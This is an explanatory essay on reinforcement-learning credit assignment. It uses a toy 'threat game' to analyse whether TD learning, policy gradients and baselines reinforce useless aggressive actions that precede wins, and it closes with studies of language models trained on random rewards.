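# Do reinforcement learners credit aggression that came before a win without causing it?

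## What does it mean to credit an action for a win it did not cause?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent shifts its behaviour toward actions that seem to have led to reward. In a game or a fight, the reward is often a single number at the end, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learning rule must then determine from that number how far to strengthen or weaken each earlier action, which is called the credit assignment problem.

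Suppose an agent threatens its opponent and wins, but would have won without the threat. If learning then makes the threat more likely, the agent becomes more aggressive without winning more often. The psychologist B. F. Skinner saw a similar mistake in pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

The classic statement of the problem is in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1961). In games such as chess and checkers, a win follows a huge number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" A simple answer is to split the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this could work only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines whose decisions were that independent could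 not solve much.

Minsky used Friedberg's learning machine, which was meant to write small computer programs, as an example of how badly credit assignment can go. The machine generated 64 random instructions, ran them, and after each success strengthened the individual instructions that had been in place. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. According to Minsky, working programs succeed because of groups of instructions, so rewarding single instructions for being present at a success taught the machine very little.

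Equal splitting is still common. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models that carry out long tasks, describes popular training methods that give one final reward and apply the same credit to every token (roughly, a word fragment) the model produced. In one software-engineering setup, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a run fails, a bad step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of good steps after it. Likewise, a pointless step in a successful run gets as much credit as the step that made it succeed.

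### The threat game

Suppose an agent meets an opponent and makes one choice, to threaten or hold back, and then the contest ends. A win brings a reward of 1 and a loss brings 0. The agent wins 90% of the time whichever it chooses, and threatening does not reduce the reward.

Every way of playing this game is equally good, so an agent that always threatens does as well as one that never does. If an agent strongly prefers threats after training, that preference came from the learning process, because nothing in the rules favours threats. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly longer example, in which only the first action affects the reward. An agent can play that problem perfectly and still have false estimates of which actions mattered.

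The rest of the vocabulary fits onto the threat game without much trouble. A policy, π(a|s), is the agent's rule giving the probability of each action a in each situation, or state, s. The return is the total reward that follows an action, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward after the action, r₂ is the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy, and the action value, q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a there. In the threat game, all of these values equal 0.9. The agent has to estimate them, and capital V and Q stand for its estimates.

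Temporal-difference (TD) learning improves these estimates by comparing each prediction with the next one. The gap between them is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that comes next. The agent then moves its old estimate a small step in the direction of the error, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, with α setting the size of the step. Say the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action and both start at 0.5. It threatens and wins. Nothing follows the end of the game, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for threatening rises to 0.55. The estimate for holding back stays at 0.5. After one game, the agent rates threats higher.

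In longer games the reward arrives many steps after most of the actions. An eligibility trace handles this by keeping a fading record of where the agent has been:

e(s) ← γλe(s), plus 1 if the agent has just visited s

Each estimate then changes by αδe(s), so a reward adjusts the estimates for earlier states in proportion to their remaining traces. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the traces fade. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a state ten steps before the last one has a trace of about 0.35, against 1 for the last. The final step before a win therefore gets nearly three times the adjustment of a step ten moves earlier, regardless of which step contributed to the win.

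Policy-gradient learning can skip the value estimates and change the action probabilities directly:

θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction of change in those numbers that makes action a more likely. The larger the return, the more the update favors repeating whatever the agent did. For example, suppose an agent threatens half the time and has one adjustable number, the log-odds of threatening. With α = 0.1, one win after a threat raises the probability of threatening from 50% to about 51.2%.

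That update looks crude, since a win was already likely. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline b(s), the expected return, from G. With a baseline of 0.9, the same win counts for only 0.1 and raises the probability of a threat to about 50.1%, while a loss counts for −0.9 and lowers it by much more. Whether these changes cancel out over many games is a separate question. In practice the baseline often comes from a critic, the part of the learner that estimates expected returns.

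What the learner is really after is the advantage, which measures how much better an action does than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s,a) = q(s,a) − v(s)

In the threat game, the advantage of threatening is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. But the agent observes only single games, and after a win the sampled advantage is +0.1. Even with a perfect baseline, the credit from any one game differs from the correct credit.

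### Causing a win

To test whether a threat caused a win, we compare the game that was played with one in which the player acted differently in the same situation, and see whether the chance of winning changes. Zhang's procedure restores the exact state before the action, runs the game from there with the original action and again with an alternative, applies the same rules to everything that follows, and compares the returns.

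Δ = E[ return with a − return with a′ | same starting state ]

If the restoration is exact and the rules are the same, the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. In the threat game Δ is zero, so the threat is a non-causal action, meaning that it did not change the chance of winning compared with the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

Δ depends on the choice of a′, since a threat can look useful compared with surrendering but useless compared with waiting. A natural choice is to draw a′ from the agent's own policy. Its expected return is then v(s), and Δ becomes the advantage. Pignatelli and colleagues therefore treat the advantage as an approximate measure of causal influence, provided the agent observes the full state. But a near-zero advantage can mean either that an action does nothing or that the agent almost always takes it. In a variant where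 threats win 95% of games and holding back wins 90%, an agent that threatens 99% of the time wins 94.95% on average. The advantage of threatening is then only 0.0005, while comparing it directly with holding back gives 0.05.

This definition is also coarser than everyday talk about causes, because it concerns chances. In a hundred games, a threat might win five that the agent would otherwise have lost and lose five that it would otherwise have won. The win rate stays the same, so Δ is zero, even though five of the wins depended on the threat. Threatening gives the agent no advantage unless it can tell the two kinds of game apart, in which case it should treat them as different states.

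An action can come before a win without causing it. If an agent threatens in every game, a threat precedes every win, whether or not threats help. Learning algorithms rely heavily on order and closeness in time, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe as a stand-in for causality. In their example, an agent must pick up a key to reach a goal behind a door. It picks up the key, makes hundreds of random moves, and then happens to reach the goal. The last few moves get more credit than picking up the key. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, notes that when a task needs a precise chain of actions and the agent slips once, the correct actions before the slip also get negative credit. Closeness in time mostly affects which actions get credit first, and TD estimates can still reach the right values with enough varied experience.

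Correlation is harder to separate from cause when win rates with and without threats differ. In a modified threat game, half the opponents are weak and always lose, and half are strong and lose 80% of the time, whatever the agent does. The overall win rate is still 90%. If the agent threatens only weak opponents, it wins 100% of the games in which it makes threats and 80% of the others, but the threats cause none of the 20-point difference. The difference disappears if one compares threats and restraint against weak opponents only, which requires knowing which opponents were weak and having some games in which the agent held back against them.

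Pignatelli and colleagues class action values as a measure of statistical correlation between actions in a state and outcomes, which is easier to learn than causal influence but more brittle when the environment changes. Action values match the causal comparison when the agent's choice depends only on the recorded state and its own random draws, but they may not when the choice depended on something missing from the record, as can happen when a program learns from another player's games.

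Zhang proves that even the sign of the credit may be impossible to determine from the records. Recast as a contest, Zhang's example has a hidden coin toss decide which of two kinds of opponent appears. The records show threats against the first kind, restraint against the second, and a win every time. If restraint would have lost to the first kind and a threat would have beaten the second, threatening raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If restraint would have beaten the first kind and a threat would have lost to the second, threatening lowers it by the same amount. Both cases produce identical records of the visible history, actions and results, so telling them apart requires either restoring the state and trying the other action or bringing in assumptions from outside the data.

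### Why contests invite the mistake

Credit is hard to assign in contests because the only reward typically comes at the end, after a long string of moves, feints, threats and retreats. A learning rule that spreads the reward over the whole string will strengthen the threats along with every other action.

The opponent may also give way for reasons of its own, such as injury, a shortage of supplies, or lack of skill. If it backs off just after a threat, the timing alone doesn't show that the threat was the cause, because it might have backed off at that point anyway. Testing this with Zhang's procedure requires restoring the opponent's state too, including any plan it had already formed. That is possible in a simulator with a programmed opponent, but mostly impossible with an animal or a person.

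Skill makes this problem worse in one respect, because a strong agent wins after nearly anything it does, so nearly any action can pick up credit. Pignatelli and colleagues discuss the general case, in which many different courses of action lead to the same result and no single decision is a bottleneck. They note that this is often harmless for performance, since good behaviour is easy to find. With aggression, that harmlessness is a problem, because an agent that has learned a useless threat keeps winning at the same rate, and a developer who watches only the win rate has no reason to look for the threat.

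### Aggression that helps, does nothing or harms

An aggressive action is a threat, an attack or any other act meant to harm an opponent or drive it off, whether or not it helps to win. Suppose an agent wins 90% of games when it holds back. If it wins 95% when it threatens, the causal credit for threatening relative to holding back is +0.05, and an agent that learns to threaten more has learned something true about the contest. If it wins 90%, the credit is zero, as in the threat game. If it wins 80%, the credit is −0.10 and the agent should stop threatening, even though most of its threats still come before a win.

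That last case is a good reason to distrust any explanation of an agent's aggression that starts by counting what came before its wins. An agent can have a harmful habit and still win most of the time if it is good enough at everything else.

The same act can also fall into different categories in different circumstances. A charge that scares off a timid rival may lose the game against one that fights back, and if the learner lumps the two rivals together, the average effect may be near zero, which is accurate for neither. The category also depends on the time horizon, which is why Zhang includes the horizon in the definition of credit. A threat that changes nothing in today's game may still make the same opponent give way next week, so it would be non-causal over one game but helpful over ten.

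## Does learning reinforce such aggression on average?

In the threat game, learning does not reinforce such aggression on average, as long as the agent learns from its own recent games and keeps trying both actions. Wins strengthen both threats and restraint, and over many games the gains cancel. A short algebraic proof shows this for policy-gradient learning. TD learning eventually gives the same result, though the agent may first threaten nearly every opponent for several hundred games.

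### The average update

Let p be the probability of threatening and θ its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that θ = 0 means the agent threatens half the time. The gradient term ∇ln π equals 1 − p for a threat and −p for holding back. If a is 1 when the agent threatens and 0 when it holds back, one formula covers both:

Δθ = αR(a − p)

R is the reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent threatens with probability p, so a − p is zero on average. The reward in this game is also independent of the action, which means that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

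E[Δθ] = α × E[R] × E[a − p] = α × 0.9 × 0 = 0

The 0.9 makes no difference here. An agent that won every game, or one game in a hundred, would also have an average update of zero.

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) give the general result that the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and ∇ln π. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Even a large and frequent reward has no average effect on the choice to threaten if it has no covariance with that choice.

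When threats do change the win rate, the same algebra gives

E[Δθ] = αp(1 − p)(q_threat − q_hold)

where the two q's are the win rates after each action. Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.2. If threats raise the win rate from 90% to 95%, θ rises by 0.0025 per game on average. If they lower it to 80%, θ falls by 0.005 per game. On average, then, the rule strengthens threats that help and weakens threats that harm.

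These averages are much smaller than the individual updates. With the same settings, a threat followed by a win adds 0.1 to θ, which is 40 times the average effect of a threat that really helps. Holding back and then winning subtracts 0.1. Losses change nothing, because R is 0, so a threat never lowers θ. In a single run, the two kinds of win may not cancel out. When Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on purely random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the models changed a lot in some runs.

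The updates still cancel on average when the agent doesn't choose evenly. At p = 0.8, a threat followed by a win adds 0.04 and holding back before a win subtracts 0.16, but the agent threatens four times as often as it holds back.

The average change in p can be slightly different from zero even when the average change in θ is zero, because probability is a nonlinear function of log-odds. At p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the probability of a threat falls by about 0.0003 per game on average. This small effect lowers the probability of whichever act the agent currently prefers, so it is not evidence that learning inherently favors aggression.

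The result also holds in longer games, including those where the learning rule credits every action with the whole final reward. Suppose the agent threatens with probability p at one position partway through a game. Averaged over everything that can happen afterwards, the update for that choice is again αp(1 − p) times the difference between the two action values, which is zero if the threat changes nothing. Equal credit for every step, which Zhang found to be common in training language models, therefore over-rewards a pointless step in any one winning run but does not favour it on average. It does add noise, because the update for the threat also depends on the luck of every other move in the game.

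Chen, Li and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their setting, a coin toss decides the reward for each response, and the training method compares that reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The resulting credit is symmetric around zero. They also found that clipping, a common limit on the size of updates, can still make a model's responses more predictable.

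### What a baseline changes

With a baseline b, the update becomes

Δθ = α(R − b)(a − p)

The new term, −αb(a − p), averages zero for the same reason as before, provided that the baseline b doesn't depend on which act the agent chose. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for any number of actions. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so when the policy's parameters change, the changes in those probabilities sum to zero. Multiplying each change by the same baseline still gives a sum of zero.

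However, the baseline affects how θ changes after each act. The table shows these changes at p = 0.5 and α = 0.2.

| Baseline | Threat, then win | Threat, then loss | Average after a threat | Average after holding back | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.01 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |

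With a baseline of 0.9, a threat followed by a win adds 0.01 and a threat followed by a loss subtracts 0.09. Over nine wins and one loss, the average change after a threat is zero, even without counting the changes after restraint. With a lower baseline, the agent tends to reinforce whatever it has just done. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour and note that it raises the probability of past actions "regardless of their quality". If the baseline is above the true win rate, the agent tends to shift away from what it has just done.

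I would expect most of the intuitive worry about rewarded aggression to come from the first row of the table.

In that setting, learning can strengthen a threat but never weaken it, so anyone who follows only the games with threats sees aggression rewarded repeatedly.

Splitting each result into parts also shows why 0.9 is the right baseline. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that treats chance events as the moves of an imaginary second player, so that a return divides into what the agent expected, what its actions added and what luck added. In the threat game, the expected part is 0.9 and the action adds 0, so luck contributes 0.1 to a win and −0.9 to a loss. Subtracting 0.9 leaves only luck, which averages zero after either act.

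However, the proof fails if the baseline depends on the action, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out. Suppose the learner subtracts 0.5 after threats and 0.9 after holding back. The average change is then +0.04 after a threat and zero after holding back, so θ rises by 0.02 per game on average even though threats have no effect on winning.

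The learner has to estimate the baseline. One popular method plays a group of games from the same starting point and subtracts the group's average reward from each game's reward. In a group of eight with seven wins, each win counts for +0.125 and the loss for −0.875. If the agent wins all eight, which happens 43% of the time at a 90% win rate, the group produces no update. The group's average includes each game's own result, which seems to break the rule that the baseline can't depend on the agent's actions. Han and Hu show that this only shrinks the average update by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, so an average update of zero stays zero.

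### The early lead in TD learning

A TD learner stores a value for each act and prefers the act with the higher value. In the one-move threat game, the update after an act is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

If the value starts at 0 and α = 0.1, its average after n tries is 0.9(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This approaches 0.9 for both threats and restraint, so neither has an advantage in the long run.

Threatening can have a value of 0.9 even though it does nothing, because an action's value includes all the rewards that follow it. Only the difference between the actions' values affects the choice. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Direct Advantage Estimation* with an agent that chooses up or down at each step. Going up earns a reward of 1, going down earns 0, and neither affects any later step. The value of going up includes all the later rewards, so it changes whenever the agent's later choices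 change those rewards. The advantage of going up leaves them out.

The problem arises early, before both estimates have reached 0.9. Suppose the agent picks the higher-valued act in 90% of games and chooses at random in the other 10%. It threatens in its first game and wins, so threats now have a value of 0.1 and restraint has 0. A later loss cuts the value of threatening by only a tenth, so it stays above zero. The agent continues to value threats more highly at least until it tries restraint and wins.

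Half of the random choices also land on threats, so the agent holds back in only about 5% of games. An estimate needs about 27 tries to come within 0.05 of 0.9 on average. The estimate for threats gets that close in about 29 games, while the estimate for restraint takes roughly 550. For much of that time the agent threatens in 95% of its games, and an observer could easily conclude that it had found threats useful.

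Restraint can overtake threatening sooner if the agent loses twice in a row after threatening. Those losses cut the estimated value of threatening from 0.9 to about 0.73, which restraint's estimate reaches after about 16 tries, or about 320 games. Once restraint has the higher estimate, the agent chooses it in 95% of games, and restraint's estimate soon rises to about 0.9. After that, both estimates keep moving around 0.9, typically by about 0.07, because α stays at 0.1, and the action with the higher estimate changes from time to time.

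If the agent breaks the first tie at random, it is as likely to favor restraint early on as it is to favor threatening. Among many such learners, about half would go through a threatening phase and half through a restrained one. On average, they would show no preference for aggression, although hardly any single learner would behave like the average.

Starting values matter in much the same way as baselines. If both values start high, at 1, a win leaves the estimate at 1, but a loss lowers it to 0.9, and the agent then switches to the other act. Low starting values make the agent stick with the first act that wins.

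An agent that is still improving can overrate threats for longer. Suppose its estimated win rates for threats and restraint are both correct at 0.5, and its actual win rate then climbs steadily to 0.9 over the next 400 games, whichever it chooses. If it threatens in 95% of those games, its estimate for threats ends at about 0.89, while its estimate for restraint gets only about 20 updates and ends near 0.74. This gap of 0.15 exists only because the estimate for restraint is out of date. It closes once the win rate levels off and the agent has chosen restraint often enough.

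### Threats several moves before the win

Eligibility traces carry the reward back to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a trace is multiplied by 0.891 at each step, so a threat four steps before the winning move receives 0.891⁴, or about 63%, of the final TD error. If that error is 0.5 and α = 0.1, the value of the winning move rises by 0.05 and the value of the threat by about 0.03.

Without traces, the first win would change only the value of the last move. The reward would travel back one step per game, so the threat would first get credit in the fifth such game at the earliest. Traces give credit sooner, both to a useless threat and to restraint at the same point in the game. They also carry back the negative errors that follow losses. Once the estimates are right, the final error is +0.1 after a win and −0.9 after a loss, which averages zero over nine wins and one loss. The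 63% of that error that traces carry back to the threat therefore also averages zero.

With discounting, a threat can raise an agent's return without changing its chance of winning. If the threat brings the win four steps sooner, for example, the win is worth about 4% more at γ = 0.99. An agent that comes to prefer this threat has correctly learned that it raises the return.

### Exploration as a randomised experiment

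Records of wins can easily mislead, as with the earlier agent that threatened only weak opponents. A learner that acts for itself can avoid crediting threats with wins they didn't cause, because its own random draws determine when it threatens.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with a similar problem in farming. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was. Fisher chose the plots at random, so that good land was equally likely to get the pesticide or go without. An agent can do the same with its opponents by tossing a coin to decide whether to make each threat. Weak opponents are then as common in the games with threats as in the games without, even if the agent doesn't know which opponents are weak.

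The policy-gradient update still averages zero even if the agent's chance of making a threat depends on what it observes. Suppose the agent threatens 90% of weak opponents and 10% of strong ones, and wins 98% of the games with threats and 82% of the others. Here p is 0.9 against weak opponents and 0.1 against strong ones, so a − p averages zero within each group. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) makes the general point that whoever chooses the interventions knows exactly how likely each one was, and can use this to control for such biases. A TD learner can avoid the bias by keeping separate values for weak and strong opponents.

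Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when an agent follows a policy that uses only information it has recorded, no unmeasured factor can influence both its action and the result. This may not hold for records of someone else's choices. In one of their examples, standard methods use such records to estimate an action's average reward as 0 when it is actually 0.4. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), a simple estimate was unbiased when the records came from a player acting at random, but biased when the player partly relied on information that the learner lacked.

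After 200 games, half with threats and half without, the measured difference in win rates is typically off by about 4 percentage points. An agent that makes no threats in only 5% of games needs about 1,000 games to measure the difference as precisely.

The zero average depends on a few conditions. First, the actions must come from the current policy. If they come from an older one, a − p no longer averages zero, and the learner has to reweight the games to correct for this.

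The agent must also keep trying every action. Suppose threats lower the win rate from 90% to 80%. The average update against them is 0.005 per game at p = 0.5 but only 0.0002 at p = 0.99, because the agent then rarely sees what happens when it holds back. A good baseline can help. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proved that, in a variant called natural policy gradient, subtracting the policy's expected reward keeps the agent trying the best action. Without a baseline, the agent may stop trying that action for good.

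For TD learning, the agent also has to store a separate value for each action in each situation. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers for many situations, so a win against one opponent can change the value it assigns to threatening another.

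## Why can one learner still settle on aggression by chance?

The average is zero across many learners, but wins after threats and wins after restraint need not cancel out within one agent. If an agent happens to threaten in its first few games, it wins most of them and threatens more often. It then gets even more wins after threats because it makes more threats.

### A rule that always ends at an extreme

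The clearest case is the linear reward-inaction rule, which comes from the study of simple learning machines. After a win, the probability of the chosen act moves a fraction α of the way towards 1. After a loss, nothing changes. If p is the probability of threatening, then

threat, then win: p ← p + α(1 − p)

restraint, then win: p ← p − αp

The agent wins 90% of games either way, so the average change in p is

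0.9 × [p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp] = 0

As with the policy gradient, the likelier act gets more frequent but smaller increases.

To see where p ends up, follow the product p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and 0 when the agent always or never threatens. Each game leaves the average of p alone but raises the average of p² by the average squared change, which is 0.9α²p(1 − p). So, on average,

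new p(1 − p) = (1 − 0.9α²) × old p(1 − p)

With α = 0.1, the product shrinks by 0.9% per game and halves about every 77 games. After 500 games it averages 0.0027, so at most 6% of the agents can still threaten with a probability between 5% and 95%. Because the shrinking never stops, every agent converges with probability 1 to either always threatening or never threatening.

Because the average change in p is zero, the average of p across agents stays the same after every game. In the long run, each agent's p is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of agents that always threaten. If all agents start at 0.5, half of them end up always threatening, and if they start at 0.7, 70% do, although threats never helped any of them.

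A smaller α delays this without changing the split. With α = 0.01, the product takes about 7,700 games to halve. Winning less often also delays it. The product takes about 690 games to halve for an agent that wins 10% of its games and 77 for one that wins 90%, so a strong player settles on a useless habit sooner than a weak one.

The agent may stop exploring for good long before p reaches 1. With α = 0.1, each win after a threat cuts the agent's remaining chance of holding back by a tenth, and that chance can shrink so quickly that the agent never holds back again. An agent that threatens in 95% of games has a 57% chance of ending up this way.

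This trap depends on the agent ignoring losses. If a loss lowered the probability of the chosen act by the same fraction α, the average change in p would be 0.1α(1 − 2p), which would move p back towards 50%. At p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, p would fall by an average of 0.8 percentage points per game, or 0.08 points for an agent that wins 99% of its games.

### Lingering without a trap

The policy-gradient rule from the previous section changes the log-odds θ by αR(a − p). Researchers call it the softmax policy gradient, after softmax, the standard formula for turning a policy's adjustable numbers into probabilities. Without a baseline, losses don't change θ under this rule either, and the probability of threatening at first drifts in much the same way. With α = 0.2, a typical agent that starts with a 50% chance of threatening threatens in roughly 30% or 70% of games after playing 100.

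The two rules behave differently near the extremes. When a softmax agent threatens 99% of the time, a win after a threat adds only 0.002 to θ, so further wins barely reinforce threatening. After 1,000 threats in a row from an even start, the agent would still hold back in about 1 game in 180. Under linear reward-inaction with α = 0.1, its chance of holding back after the same run would be less than 1 in 10⁴¹.

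By a theorem about martingales, the mathematical term for fair games, a quantity with an average change of zero and steps of limited size eventually either settles on a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. θ can't settle, because at any finite value the next win moves it again by about as much as the last one did. It therefore keeps swinging, and an agent that nearly always threatens will at some point pass through 50% again and go on to nearly always hold back.

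Moving back from an extreme could take the agent a very long time, because the updates to θ cancel out on average. In 100 games at p = 0.99, about 89 wins after threats add a total of 0.18 to θ, and an average of 0.9 wins after restraint subtract 0.18. The agent can return only by chance, and the variance of its steps is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If a developer stops training after a fixed number of games, the agent may well be near an extreme.

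### How a baseline slows the drift

A good baseline makes each step smaller. In the threat game the reward doesn't depend on the act, so the variance of one update is

α² × E[(R − b)²] × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the variance without a baseline is 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.009, because R² averages 0.9. A baseline of 0.9 reduces the variance to a tenth of that, 0.04 × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0009, because (R − 0.9)² averages 0.09.

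After 100 games with this baseline, a typical agent has drifted only to about 43% or 57%, and it needs about 1,000 games to drift as far as it would in 100 games without the baseline. The baseline slows the drift more for agents that win more often. With it, an agent that wins half its games needs twice as many games to drift as far, and one that wins 99% needs a hundred times as many. But the baseline only slows the drift, because the average update is zero with or without it.

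### Committal behaviour

Variance is only part of the explanation. Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give the same variance. Such baselines exist because setting a baseline too low by some amount adds as much variance as setting it too high by the same amount. The low baselines produced the committal behaviour described earlier, while the high ones kept the agent exploring.

In one test, agents had to cross a maze of four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were nearby, and one worth 1 was in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agents got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more, though they didn't fully reach the best policy.

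Most of their analysis concerns the natural policy gradient, which divides the softmax update by p(1 − p) so that updates no longer shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. When the steps are small, it changes p by αR(a − p). This is the linear reward-inaction rule again, so one would expect it to trap agents.

A learner can settle on the worse action by chance even when the other is clearly better. Chung and colleagues gave an agent a repeated choice between an action that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0, with a baseline of −1. Because a reward of 0 is still above that baseline, the learning rule makes the agent more likely to repeat the worse action each time it tries it. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5, 14 or 22 ended on the worse action, with the number rising as the step size increased. They also proved that with any fixed baseline below zero, the agent has some chance of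 choosing the worse action forever.

Lowering the variance doesn't always help. With three actions that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the lowest possible variance can provably leave the agent permanently choosing a worse action. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has more variance but always leads to the best action, because it makes that action count as a success and the others as failures. No baseline can separate the two acts in the threat game this way, because they have the same value.

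Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, quantified this idea as the committal rate. Suppose an agent takes the same action a in every game, and let π be its probability of choosing a after t games. The committal rate is the largest power k for which tᵏ(1 − π) stays bounded as t grows. The rate is 1 if the chance of choosing another action falls like 1/t, and infinite if it falls exponentially.

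They proved that the softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1 and that the natural policy gradient, when it learns from sampled actions, has an infinite one. A rate of 1 is the dividing line because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … adds up to infinity, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Chances that shrink exponentially have a finite sum, so the agent may never try anything else. To be sure of finding the best action, a learner must have a rate of at most 1 for every worse action. That isn't sufficient, since a learner that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 and finds nothing.

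Mei and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of methods, a learner certain to reach the best policy can't approach it faster than about 1/t, and a faster learner will sometimes fail to reach it. They used this to explain why the results of popular methods related to the natural gradient vary so much from one random seed to the next. They suggest training several agents and keeping the one that scores best. That would not help in the threat game, because agents that always threaten and agents that never do win equally often.

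These guarantees of finding the best action all assume that one action is better than the rest. Mei and colleagues also assume that each action gives the same positive reward every time, and leave noisy rewards as an open question. The threat game meets neither condition. The difference between the two rules still matters there, since it concerns what happens when an agent keeps repeating one act, and the calculations above show the same contrast with random wins. But the softmax guarantee doesn't carry over, because it relies on the average update pushing the learner towards the better action, and in the threat game no action is better unless threatening itself reduces the reward.

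### Random rewards in language models

Researchers have run experiments similar to the threat game on language models, rewarding their answers to mathematics problems at random. None of these experiments measured aggression, but they show what happens to a model's habits when no habit can affect the reward.

The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of the group-average method described earlier. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets the credit

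A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Chen and colleagues point out that every token in an answer gets that answer's credit. In the earlier group of eight answers with seven wins, after dividing by the group's standard deviation, each token of a winning answer gets +0.38 and each token of the losing one gets −2.65.

GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability is a set fraction, often 20%, above its value when the model wrote the answers, GRPO stops raising it. A similar limit applies to decreases.

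Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and rewarded each answer with 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Gains were also large when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though they came at different speeds.

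Before training, 65% of the model's answers included Python code, which it could not run. After training on random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer used code or was correct, the share reached 95.6%. The model's answers with code were right far more often than those without it, so its accuracy rose too.

By contrast, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse under random rewards.

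### The dispute over the cause

Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. A token with a probability of 85% never reaches the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it to 102%, but a rare token reaches it quickly. Over many random updates, this asymmetry would favour whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, in three different ways, the reliable gains disappeared, and performance could rise or fall depending on the random seed.

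A rise in one habit is weak evidence of such a bias by itself. A linear reward-inaction learner that started with code in 65% of its answers would end up always using code in 65% of runs, by luck alone. The contrast with the unclipped runs is better evidence, because in those runs the habit rose or fell depending on the seed, as it would by pure chance. If clipping works this way, the average update in the threat game would no longer be zero. An agent that already threatened 85% of the time would tend to threaten more, and one that rarely threatened would tend to threaten less.

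Chen and colleagues think clipping is too rare to explain the gains. In their runs with the same Qwen model, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. Their model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. A stronger version of Llama also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed.

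Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. They measured how much credit random rewards take away, on average, from correct answers. In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when 8 are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models are more stable. It seems less able to explain why a model would improve, since random rewards still take some credit away from correct answers.

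They also worked out a two-action case, which is close to the threat game. For small steps without clipping, random rewards make the policy more one-sided on average when the probability of an action is between 17.6% and 82.4%. Outside that range, the policy becomes slightly more even. An undecided agent would therefore tend to develop a preference, but it would be no more likely to favor threats than the other action.

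Alternatively, the model may have already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both scored zero. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it could not have memorised. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

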